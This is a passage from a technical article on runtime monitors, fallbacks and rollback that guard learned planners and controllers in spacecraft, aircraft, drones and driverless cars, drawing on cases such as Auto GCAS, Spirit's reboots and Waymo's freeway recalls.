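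Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limit or by making its manoeuvre stronger, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority. There is less reason to make that compromise with a learned planner. A spacecraft that keeps alternating between thrusting forwards and braking wastes propellant, and unless it acts to end the cycle, it may continue until the tank is empty.

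### Giving control back

On the F-16, control returned smoothly as soon as the pilot turned away from the limit. A pilot can notice the intervention and do something else, but a trained network is usually fixed. If the backup returns the vehicle to the state where the trip happened, the planner will probably repeat the command that caused it.

The docking example shows how returning control too early can use up the margin. After the switch trips at 3.12 metres, the backup brakes for 13 seconds and slows the craft to 0.11 m/s. The craft then passes the switch's test again, because it could accelerate for one more second and still stop. If the switch returns control immediately, the bad waypoint produces another second of thrust, and the switch trips again. Every decision follows the switch's rule, but the craft stops 1 centimetre from the target instead of 24.

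Making the test for returning control stricter than the test for taking it away prevents this. For example, the switch could return control only if the craft could accelerate for another 10 seconds and still stop. From rest, that takes 1 metre. After stopping at 24 centimetres, the craft would have to back away to 1 metre before the planner could resume.

A waiting period also prevents rapid switching, but the problem that caused the trip, such as a broken sensor, may still be present when the period ends. Before returning control, the software should check the vehicle's health and have the planner produce a new command from the current state while the backup is still in charge. If the monitor would reject that command, the backup should keep control. The software can also count trips and stop returning control after a set number.

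That last rule is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a person or a separate procedure releases it. Safe mode usually works this way. Latching stops control from switching back and forth between the planner and the backup, and it gives people time to find out what triggered the backup, but a false alarm can mean days of lost work. JPL's *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* notes that unnecessary entries into safe mode harm a mission's performance.

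The rule for returning control should also depend on the purpose of the override. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery guardrails, which prevent one specific violation, from reversionary guardrails, which switch to another controller that can finish the mission. An override that only prevents a collision has to return control eventually, or the mission stops. If the backup can complete the docking, there is much less reason to return control to a planner that may be unreliable.

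Ideally, control would be guaranteed to return to the planner within a fixed number of steps, but this may be impossible if the planner keeps issuing bad commands. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem with mission planning for uncrewed aircraft. The shield in their paper, *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, guarantees a deadline where possible and otherwise chooses corrections that allow a quick return if the planner's later commands help. It can also handle further failures during the recovery. A fixed network may never issue such helpful commands, so a mission would still need a latch for repeated trips.

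### A recovery deadline in place of a latch

A latch can also interrupt a controller that was about to solve the problem. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found this in simulations of AMPLE-GNC. In this system, a small language model turns instructions into formal plans, a second component checks the plans against constraints, and a learned controller adapts to actuator faults. A shield with nine safety rules surrounds all three.

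The learned controller estimates during flight how the actuators have changed and adjusts its commands. A fault may disturb the spacecraft before the controller has adapted, and if the shield responds with a safe hold that latches, the controller cannot finish adapting. Shojaei therefore set a deadline, after which the shield takes over if the spacecraft has not recovered.

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses results from runs kept out of training. From 99 recovery times, for instance, engineers could choose the 95th shortest as the deadline. A new recovery would then have at least a 95% chance of meeting it, provided the recovery comes from the same mix of faults. With its deadline, the shield left the learned controller in charge 94.5% of the time and still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

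The controller's success depended heavily on whether it had trained on similar faults:

| Fault or condition | Share recovered by the learned controller |
|---|---|
| Actuator pushes the wrong way, within the training range | 97.8% |
| Actuator is too strong or too weak, within the training range | 94.4% |
| Faults outside the training range, after retraining | 57–67% |

Within the training range, neither a conventional controller that did not account for faults nor a network trained from scratch to do the whole job recovered from any fault. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the faults in actuator strength. Outside the range, the learned controller did worse when trained on four times as much data of the same kind. A wider variety of simulated faults helped more than a larger number of similar ones.

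These results support giving a capable controller time to recover, but mainly from faults it has trained on. On other faults it fails in at least a third of cases, and the statistical guarantee behind the deadline may no longer hold. The results also concern a learned controller rather than a planner. The language model, which is closer to a learned planner, always produced output in a valid form, but it translated only 38% of unfamiliar instructions exactly, or 48% after training on more varied wording. A recovery deadline would not detect a valid plan for the wrong task.

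The deadline must also leave the backup enough time to work. At 4 metres and 0.2 m/s, the docking craft has to start braking within 10 seconds, even with all its thrusters working. The backup must take over by then, even if the controller usually recovers from a thruster fault within 15 seconds.

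## Choosing a fallback that is safe from every state

Brat and Pai recommend that engineers verify that the fallback is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it. They add that it should cover every foreseeable operating condition, be available on demand, and keep working in the conditions that make the main system fail. One manoeuvre will rarely meet that standard for a whole mission, so designers usually have to choose different fallbacks for different phases.

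| Fallback | Where it works | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A rover on firm ground | A car on a railway crossing, or a spacecraft that keeps drifting |
| Safe mode | A satellite far from other objects, with charge in its battery | Beside another spacecraft, or during an engine burn that has to finish |
| Conventional controller that finishes the task | Landing, docking or entering orbit | After a fault in a sensor or thruster that this controller also needs |
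| Escape manoeuvre | An aircraft diving at the ground | Where something blocks the way out, or fuel is low |
| Stored alternative plan | A routine day's observations | When the vehicle is not in the state the plan assumes |

A stored plan needs the least computing, but it is valid only near the conditions engineers prepared it for. Suppose a satellite's stored plan assumes a full battery at noon. If the learned planner has already used half the charge when the monitor trips, the stored plan could drain the rest. The software therefore has to check an entry condition, such as a minimum charge, before starting the plan, and it needs another fallback if the check fails.

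### Where there is no safe stop

A Mars lander's fallback has to land the craft. If the engines shut down 1 km above the surface during a descent at 80 metres a second, the lander will hit the ground about ten seconds later at nearly 120 metres a second. Some landers can hover while the software recovers, but one minute of hovering on Mars takes as much propellant as changing speed by about 220 metres a second. The fallback can aim for something easier than the planner's goal, such as the nearest flat ground instead of the best site for science, which also makes it easier to test.

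Entering orbit is similar because a craft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine near its closest approach, and an ordinary safe mode that shut down the engine would let it fly past. In December 2010, the main engine of Japan's Akatsuki probe failed during its braking burn at Venus, and the probe circled the Sun for five years before it could try again.

If a computer fault interrupts such a burn, the fallback has to restart the engine and make up the lost braking. Suppose the burn has to remove 1,000 metres a second in 25 minutes, and the computer takes two minutes to restart. The craft loses 80 metres a second of braking and has to burn for somewhat more than two minutes longer than planned, because braking becomes less effective as the craft moves away from the planet.

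Near another spacecraft, a craft stays stopped only while its thrusters keep correcting its position. Suppose a craft in low orbit stops 3 metres behind its target, measured between their centres, and shuts down its thrusters while still drifting away at one millimetre a second. That backward speed puts it in a slightly lower, faster orbit, and about half an hour later it passes less than 3 metres below the target. A docking craft's fallback must therefore either finish the docking or move the craft far enough away to give people time to respond.

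### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014. It performs an automatic escape manoeuvre to protect a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. It contains no learned planner, but it has a longer service record than the experimental systems that guard learned planners.

The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now and compares that path with a stored terrain map. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* divides the path into a delay, a roll to wings level with a 5 g pull, and a climb. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the autopilot carries out the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The pilot can end the recovery at any time.

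Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how this saved a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and climbed.

The designers ranked their three priorities, and preventing collisions comes last:

1. Do no harm. The system should manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
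2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission, which may include low flying and close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Because of the first two priorities, the fallback is unavailable in some states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that forbid automatic recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, at very low speed, at an excessively high angle of attack, or when a subsystem that Auto GCAS needs has failed. A conscious pilot can still fly the aircraft then. On an uncrewed vehicle, the designers would need another fallback for each of those states.

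The ranking also depends on having a pilot. *Do not interfere* comes second because a fighter pilot may have good reasons to fly close to the ground, and because a pilot annoyed by the system can turn it off. Both concerns are weaker with a learned planner.

To limit nuisance trips, the developers measured the margin in time. A fixed height would not work, because the height a recovery needs depends on the dive. At a steady 200 metres a second, a 5 g pull uses about 130 metres of height from a 30-degree dive and about 480 metres from a 60-degree dive, not counting the height lost during the delay and the roll. A margin of 1.5 seconds adds 150 metres in the first case and 260 in the second.

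Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* how test flights set the timing for Auto GCAS. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The nuisance budget is the time between the latest pull-up that pilots found comfortable and the last moment at which a full recovery would clear the ground. If Auto GCAS acts within that time, an attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

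Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn the pilots' trust. A neural network has no comfort threshold, but engineers could adapt the method by measuring how much time remains before the last possible recovery in the planner's successful simulated runs. They could then set the monitor to trip only when less time remains than in those runs, provided that still leaves the fallback enough room.

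The development tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. Skoog says the testers planned to begin each type of run with at least four seconds to spare, then reduce that margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. They would stop earlier if the crew reached their comfort threshold.

In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That is about one aircraft a year. The figures may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives the same numbers, and its fleet details are from about 2019.

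Counting saves also takes judgement. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) reports that Lockheed Martin considered one of three activations on F-22 fighters a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. And a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the record was good enough for the US Navy to decide to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

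### Choosing among fallbacks in flight

Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre for one hazard. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built a system that chooses among three fallbacks for an eight-rotor drone. The system ran on its own computers and guarded a conventional commercial autopilot that followed waypoints. Ancel, Moore and colleagues give the responses to each hazard in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*.

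| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately | 1 |
| Less than 200 seconds of flight left in the battery | Land immediately | 1 |
| Pilot's radio link fails | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet (15 metres) | Hover | 3 |
| Possible loss of control | Continue, fly to the landing point or land immediately | Depends on the response |

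For the last hazard, the software combines the chance of losing control with the chance that the falling drone would seriously injure or kill somebody. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes two moments from a test flight when the estimated chance of losing control was 10%. At one of them, the chance of a casualty after a crash was 31%, so the software recommended flying to the landing point. At the other, the drone would have hit a building that sheltered the people inside, so the chance of a casualty was zero and the software recommended no change.

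If several hazards occur together, the software picks the highest-priority response, then checks whether the autopilot can carry it out. The drone needs working navigation to hover, and it needs both working navigation and valid coordinates to reach an assigned landing point. It may attempt an immediate landing from any state.

In 61 flights from August 2021 to July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights up to October 2023, it could command the autopilot. On one of those flights, it ordered two hovers, a flight to the landing point and an immediate landing, each time following the priorities correctly. Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost at once in nearly all cases.

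The flights show that the system can choose and start a fallback. They provide little evidence about whether the fallback would have ended safely, because the pilot took over after each manoeuvre and flew the drone past the hazard. The buildings and crowds were virtual. The immediate landing began in a narrow gap between two buildings, over a dense crowd, and the pilot stopped it within seconds. Over a real crowd, a controlled descent might have been better than an uncontrolled fall, but it could still have injured people.

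The fallbacks also ran on the autopilot the system was guarding. If the autopilot's regular signal is missing for ten seconds, the software treats the autopilot as failed and may tell it to land, which a failed autopilot may be unable to do. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly reliable controller for such failures.

The autopilot also had its own fallback. When a radio signal weakened near a virtual building, the autopilot started flying to its landing point before the new system could command a hover. Nothing went wrong, but designers have to know which fallback takes priority when two respond to the same situation.

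### Fallbacks that made things worse

NASA lost its Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006 after ten years in space. The agency's review board traced the loss to a command engineers had sent to the wrong memory address five months earlier. After a routine adjustment of its solar panels, the orbiter reported several alarms and then turned to an orientation meant to be safe. That orientation exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and eventually both batteries ran down.

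The orbiter couldn't report the problem because the bad command had also affected where its antenna pointed. According to the board, the programmed safety response did not check whether the new orientation was thermally safe. A safe mode has to satisfy the temperature, power and communication limits together, even when some of the stored data it relies on is wrong.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over. The car dragged her underneath it for about 6 metres, at up to roughly 11 km an hour.

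When the software cannot determine which of two states the vehicle is in, it should choose the fallback that does less harm if its estimate is wrong. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another one, but it was dangerous here because the software was wrong about the car's state. After a side impact, staying put might block a lane, but moving can kill a person who is under the car.

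Waymo says its driverless cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But so many asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Suppose 20 people answer requests for help from cars, and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they answer 40 a minute. If a power cut produces 100 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a car joining it has to wait 15 minutes. Waiting for help may therefore work well for a single car but fail when one event leaves the whole fleet needing help at once. Companies can withdraw a service or a software version after such an event, but the vehicles already on the road still need a safe fallback.

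### Checking the fallback from each state

Engineers can look for these problems before they choose a fallback:

1. List the states in which a trip can occur. For each phase of the mission, include the vehicle's position, speed, fuel and charge, and the fault that might have caused the trip.
2. Simulate the fallback from each state, with the largest permitted delays and errors. Continue until the vehicle reaches a condition in which it can stay.
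3. Reserve the fuel, power and time the fallback needs, and stop the planner from using them.
4. Find every point at which the fallback needs a person. Remove that need, or specify what the vehicle will do if nobody answers in time.

Suppose the docking craft's fallback is to brake and then back away to 100 metres at 0.1 m/s. Stopping takes up to 0.23 m/s of speed change, because the planner may have accelerated the craft during the delay. Starting and ending the retreat take another 0.1 m/s each, so the planner has to leave enough propellant for at least 0.43 m/s. The retreat takes about 16 minutes and uses about 15 kJ at 15 watts.

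| State when the monitor trips | Is the fallback safe? | What the designers could change |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment working | Yes, from 3.8 metres or more at 0.2 m/s | Nothing |
| One braking thruster lost | Yes, from 6.4 metres or more | Keep the larger distance throughout the approach |
| Range sensor stuck | Only if the craft can measure its speed another way | Add a second sensor, or time the retreat with an accelerometer |
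| In shadow with 7 kJ in the battery | No, because the battery runs out halfway | Approach only in sunlight, or carry a larger battery |
| Docking latches half closed | No, because pulling away could break them | Finish closing the latches, or release them first |

The retreat also has to end somewhere the craft can stay. A craft 100 metres from its target, with a leftover speed of one millimetre a second along the orbit, would drift back to the target in about nine hours. That might be enough time for operators to respond, but not if the next contact is ten hours away. The designers would then need a longer retreat or a craft that can hold its position by itself.

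A fallback's dependence on human help is easy to miss when people are always present in tests. On Langley's drone, a hover near an obstacle was meant to give the pilot time to take control. With no pilot, the drone would hover until its battery ran low, then land at once beside the obstacle. A spacecraft that waited for help in the same way could hold its position until it used up its propellant. A time limit on each waiting state, with another fallback when it expires, would prevent this.

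### Safe commands that make the mission impossible

A planner can ruin a mission without endangering the vehicle. It might skip a required stop, or take a safe detour that leaves too little fuel for the rest of the journey. A monitor that checks only for collisions would allow both.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that checks the mission as well as safety. For each command, it predicts several steps ahead to check whether the car would stay safe and whether it could still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on the remaining fuel. If either check fails, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

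In a driving simulator test, each method ran 108 times with faults inserted into the commands of a rule-based planner. With no monitor, 44% of missions succeeded. The success rate was also 44% with a conventional Simplex monitor, which detected none of the mission faults, but rose to 73% with the new monitor. In a smaller test with a learned source of commands, success rose from 28% to 75% over 36 runs per method.

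A mission, like a vehicle, can become unrecoverable before it breaks any rule. Predicting further ahead helped the monitor up to a point. With one-step prediction, the success rate was 52% and the monitor used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, success rose to 72% and fallback use fell to about five times per run. Predicting eight steps raised success by only one more percentage point.

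The fallback had activated in all 30 runs that still failed. In 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety condition, and 21 were in dense traffic. Nine of the failures involved late or missing detection. But slowing down and keeping to a lane cannot return a car to a checkpoint it has missed. Tsai and Hariri suggest adding stronger recovery control and a way to replan the mission.

A spacecraft's planner could make the same mistake with propellant. Suppose a craft has enough propellant left to change its speed by 10 m/s. It needs 8 m/s to leave a crowded orbit at the end of its mission and must reserve 0.43 m/s for the docking fallback. An otherwise safe inspection that uses 2 m/s would leave 8 m/s. The craft could still retreat from the target, but it would then have too little propellant to leave the orbit. The monitor should therefore reject the inspection before it starts.

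## Returning to an earlier plan, model or software version

A fallback acts within seconds but leaves whatever caused the trip on board. Rollback removes the cause by returning the planner, or something it depends on, to a state that has worked before. This can take minutes or weeks, and the fallback has to keep the vehicle safe in the meantime.

| What goes back | When it helps | What it leaves in place |
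|---|---|---|
| The current plan | One route or schedule is bad | A planner that may produce another bad one |
| Model weights (the numbers a network learned) | A retrained network does worse | Errors in the code and settings around the network |
| Parameters | Somebody set a wrong limit, gain or scale | Errors in the code that uses them |
| The software image (the whole program) | An update brought in a bug | Bad data in storage |
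| The way of operating | The planner is at fault, or nobody knows yet what is | Faults in equipment that both ways of operating use |

Reverting only the faulty part loses the least work, but engineers have to know which part it is. If they don't, it is usually safer to go back further than necessary and then restore the newer parts one at a time.

### How an automatic return works

If a new version stops the vehicle from receiving commands, people on the ground cannot undo it, so the vehicle must be able to go back by itself. Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, describe several of the necessary parts on a 6U CubeSat. A complete design would work like this:

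1. Protect a copy that works. The CubeSat's flight computer has a read-only "golden image" of its basic software, which starts after every power reset. Updates go into a separate image.
2. Check the new version for damage before running it. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. The CubeSat's experiment computer stores checksums and keeps two copies of its critical system files, so it can repair one from the other.
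3. Run the new version on trial, and keep it only if operators confirm it.
4. Restart the computer if the software hangs. A watchdog is a timer that forces a restart unless the software resets it in time. On the CubeSat's flight computer, the lowest-priority task has to do this every 10 seconds, so a more urgent task that takes over the processor will trigger a restart.
5. Count the restarts in memory that survives them. After a set number, start the protected copy.
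6. Go back automatically if the trial ends without confirmation. The CubeSat returns to its golden image at the next start if the updated image fails.
7. Run a timer for lost contact. If no command arrives for several days, return to the earlier software and radio settings, because the new ones may be blocking the commands.

The trial has to last long enough for people to confirm the new version. Suppose a satellite starts a new version and has contact with the ground 6, 16 and 26 hours later. The satellite sends its data at the first contact, the team studies it for 8 hours, and the confirmation goes up at 16 hours. A 12-hour trial would always end before the confirmation could arrive. A 20-hour trial works if both contacts succeed, and a 30-hour trial still works if one of them fails. Operators should also avoid starting a trial that could end during a landing or an engine burn, when a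 restart could destroy the vehicle.

A protected copy gets out of date. An image from before launch lacks every later correction, and it may treat a broken thruster as working. The copy should therefore only keep the vehicle powered and in contact, and accept new software.

### Spirit's reboots

Restarting the computer often clears a fault, but not if the fault is in stored data. NASA's Spirit rover, which had no learned planner, developed such a fault on 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after it landed on Mars. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson trace the fault to how the software kept track of files.

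Spirit stored its data files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Whenever the computer started, it built a table of those files in its working memory. The table included deleted files, so deleting a file did not shrink it. On 21 January, a batch of new files made the table grow until it used all the free working memory. The task writing the files stopped, and a health monitor detected this and restarted the computer. The restart cleared the working memory, but the software rebuilt the same table from flash and ran out of memory again.

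The Spirit rover loaded alternate copies of its software at successive restarts, but this did not help because every copy read the same flash memory. It waited 15 minutes before each of the first two restarts and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, to give people on Earth time to intervene. It rebooted more than 125 times, according to The Planetary Society's *Spirit is "In Recovery"*.

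The stopped task also held a file system lock that the shutdown procedure needed, so Spirit could not switch itself off at night. Its batteries ran down until a separate hardware protection disconnected them.

The engineers regained control on 24 January with a command that the rover's hardware could process by itself. The command made the software start in "crippled mode", using a small, empty file system in working memory instead of the one in flash. The setting disappeared whenever the power went off, so the engineers had to resend the command each morning. Eleven sols later, they erased the flash memory piece by piece, checking both copies of the software after each piece, and then rebuilt the file system. Science resumed the next sol.

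A restart counter should choose another copy of the program and, after several failures, also make the computer start without its stored data. Spirit's engineers added this fallback in April 2004, along with a second watchdog that cuts the power if the shutdown procedure hangs. A learned planner that crashes whenever it reads a damaged terrain map would need the same protection, because a version with older weights would read the same map.

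Watchdog timers can also miss a fault. *msl sol 200 anomaly*, a copy of a NASA lesson, describes how flash memory errors made several software tasks hang on the Curiosity rover in 2013. The computer could no longer switch off to let the batteries recharge. The watchdogs should have restarted it, but the software kept resetting the timers. The rover could have lost power within three to six days. Within 16 hours of the first error message, controllers used a hardware command to switch to the backup computer. That computer had the same software and the same type of flash memory, so it might have failed in the same way.

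The CubeSat's watchdog could miss a similar fault. A task that waits forever for a lock uses no processor time, so the lowest-priority task can keep running and resetting the timer. Curiosity's engineers added a watchdog that limits how long the computer can stay on, so it does not need to detect that a task has hung.

### What has to go back together

A learned planner's weights work only with the code and parameters they were trained for. Suppose an old docking network was trained on distances divided by 1,000 metres, and its replacement on distances divided by 100 metres. After a bad approach, the operators restore the old weights but leave the new scale in place. A target 5 metres away now reaches the network as 0.05, which represented 50 metres in its training. Each file would still pass its checksum, because none is damaged. Engineers can prevent this by storing the code, weights and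 parameters as one numbered set, with a checksum for the whole set.

The monitor may also belong in that set. BetterNet, for example, was fitted to one network, so its predictions may be meaningless for different weights. Stored data also has to match, because older code may not be able to read a map that newer code wrote.

Returning to an earlier version, however, should not restore old records of the vehicle's condition. If the docking craft returns to a set that its engineers saved before a thruster failed, it must not return to the 3.8-metre limit, which was based on all its thrusters working. It also should not restore an old propellant figure.

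Software cannot return the vehicle to an earlier state. After an unexpected restart, Spirit's software no longer had a record of where the main antenna was pointing, although the antenna had not moved. At the next scheduled contact that needed this antenna, the software could not aim it, declared a radio fault and changed the rate at which the rover received commands. This change further puzzled the engineers, who were already trying to explain the rover's silence.

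An earlier plan can be wrong if the vehicle's state has changed since the plan was made. If the plan was for a rover to drive 30 metres north, and a bad command has since moved the rover 12 metres east, the same instruction now takes it over different ground. After a rollback, the software should measure the vehicle's present state and make a new plan from there.

The vehicle also keeps moving during the rollback. If the docking craft needs two minutes to restart its computer and drifts at 0.2 m/s, it travels 24 metres. The fallback has to stop the craft before the restart or run on another computer.

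### Models that train on board

When a model trains on the vehicle, there may be no copy of the new weights on the ground and little time to test them. Hobbs and colleagues trained their learned planner only on the ground. They expect that onboard training would make safety depend heavily on monitors and overrides.

Lupu and colleagues trained a network aboard their CubeSat in August and December 2025. The network was a perception model rather than a planner. It marked which parts of a thermal image showed the Moon, and conventional software calculated how to turn the satellite towards it. The researchers chose 40 images from orbit, labelled them on the ground and sent up the labels, which took up 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for new weights. In August, training took about 13 minutes in two stages, and the second stage started from the weights the first had produced in orbit.

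The satellite used the August weights in experiments until December and the December weights in January 2026, when it eventually tracked the Moon steadily. Some earlier attempts had overshot badly, including two in January with the December weights. One cause was a gain mistakenly set to 2, which made the software command turns twice as large as it should have. Another was that the software was using old camera frames. Returning to the August weights would have fixed neither problem. Once the settings were corrected, it would also have created an untested combination, because the August weights never flew with those settings.

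The experiment computer had a snapshot of its file system from launch, and a separate microcontroller could trigger a return to it. This is useful if an experiment damages the system, but the snapshot predates all the training in orbit, so restoring it would probably discard what the network had learned about the Moon. A rollback point for an onboard model should be newer and contain more:

- the weights from before and after each training run
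- the images, labels and training settings that produced them
- the code and control settings that ran with those weights
- results on a fixed set of test images that no training run has used

Storage is not much of an obstacle. A hundred versions of these weights would take 650 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the CubeSat's one-terabyte drive.

Deciding whether the new weights should replace the old ones is harder. Lupu and colleagues set aside 20% of their images for testing, which is only eight images, so each one changes the pass rate by 12.5 percentage points. The test images should also include conditions from before the latest training, because a network can get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. For a planner, even a large set of labelled images would not be enough, since its mistakes may appear only after the vehicle has followed several commands. The new planner would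 have to run in simulation, or on the vehicle with the old planner still in control.

### Keeping the old way of operating

If nobody can find the fault, operators can stop using the planner altogether, provided they still know how to work without it. Perseverance's team kept this option when it introduced the search-based Onboard Planner in stages. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists an exercise on 10 August 2023, two months before the planner entered regular use, in which staff practised switching from fixed sequences to the planner and back.

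By 29 January 2025, the team had gone back to fixed sequences only for a solar conjunction and a flight software update, both of which it could prepare for. It had recorded 25 anomalies related to the new system, including problems with ground software, but none had forced it to stop using the planner. This shows that the team can go back when it has planned to, but it has not had to do so in an emergency.

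Returning from an onboard planner to a master sequence takes work because a planner file lacks the fixed times for sleep and heating that a master sequence needs, as Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust*. People have to write a new sequence, and the rover needs a fallback that lets it wait until they finish.

Waldram also describes the drawbacks of switching regularly between the two ways of operating. Ground software would have to support both indefinitely, staff would need training in both, and the mission would need procedures for each switch. Planning would take longer, and operators might make more mistakes. The team therefore tried to make the planner handle every kind of activity, even where it was a poor fit. To protect the rover's sample-handling arm, for instance, operators sometimes have to keep the rover awake across several activities when the planner might otherwise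 let it sleep.

If staff rarely use the old way of operating, though, they will forget it, and new staff may never learn it. A mission that relies on being able to return to the old way should rehearse it regularly, even if the planner is working well.

### Taking freeways away from a fleet

Operators can also keep the software but restrict what it is allowed to do, as Waymo has done with its driverless cars on freeways. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report does not specify which parts of the software were learned.

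Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The recall report says freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, says freeway rides began returning gradually in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in every market the same day. The company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless cars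 continued to carry passengers on city streets. Within days, Waymo also issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Returning to an earlier software version would probably not have helped, because cars had entered construction zones both before and after the June update. Removing freeways from the permitted routes reduced the risk without requiring a fault-free version. It also applied to the whole fleet at once, which matters when thousands of vehicles running the same software can make the same mistake.

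California will lift its ban when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. The fault reappeared more than four months after freeway operations began to resume, so a few weeks without a recurrence would be weak evidence. A better test would be the number of construction zones the cars had handled correctly, including unplanned ones and ones with badly placed cones.

A company can withdraw authority this way only from vehicles it can reach. For a spacecraft that is often out of contact, engineers could make the planner's authority expire unless operators renew it. If no renewal arrived, the craft would return to a conventional planner or a stored plan, including when operators had found a fault but could not yet contact the craft.

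## Testing the planner and the envelope before flight

Before a learned planner flies inside a safety envelope, engineers have to support three separate claims about it.

| Claim | Suitable methods | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor and fallback are correct under stated assumptions | Model checking, reachability analysis, code review | An assumption is false |
| The planner performs well enough | Large numbers of simulations, stress testing | The vehicle meets a situation that nobody simulated |
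| Planner, monitor and fallback work together in closed loop | Tests with the flight processor and hardware, fault injection | A fault occurs that nobody injected |

No single method covers all three. Chien (2022) notes in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that past missions have combined formal methods, informal analysis, testing, runtime techniques and operating procedures.

The first claim is the best suited to proof, because a monitor and a fallback can be small and engineers have written down their rules. A model checker explores every order of events in a simplified model of a program and reports any sequence that breaks a stated rule, so it suits the logic that hands control from planner to backup. Reachability analysis suits the vehicle's motion because it calculates every state the vehicle could enter if disturbances stay within given bounds, as Abate and colleagues' software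 did for their rotating platform. Shojaei went further with a machine-checked proof that the predictor in AMPLE-GNC is sound. All these results depend on their assumptions. For example, a proof that the docking craft stops in time may assume a delay of at most 3 seconds, which engineers have to test separately.

Proofs about the planner's network are much harder to get. Hobbs and colleagues report that formal methods for neural networks still work only for small state spaces and short periods. One reason is the number of cases to check. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. Such a network follows a different linear formula for each combination of active and inactive units. Even a network with two layers of 32 units, the smallest size that Hobbs and colleagues describe as typical, has 2⁶⁴ combinations in principle. Most of them can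 never occur, but the verification software has to establish which ones can.

The problem gets worse over time because each decision changes the vehicle's state, which becomes the network's next input, so the software has to carry a set of possible states forward. To avoid leaving out a possible state, it usually makes the set slightly too large at each step. If every step widened the set by an unnecessary 5%, after 100 steps it would be about 130 times too wide, and the software could no longer determine whether the vehicle stays within its limits.

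A proof also needs a precise statement. "Keep the sensor 45 degrees from the Sun" is precise, but loose sand is hard to define in terms of camera pixels. Most evidence about a planner's performance therefore comes from running it many times.

### Remote Agent takes over Deep Space 1

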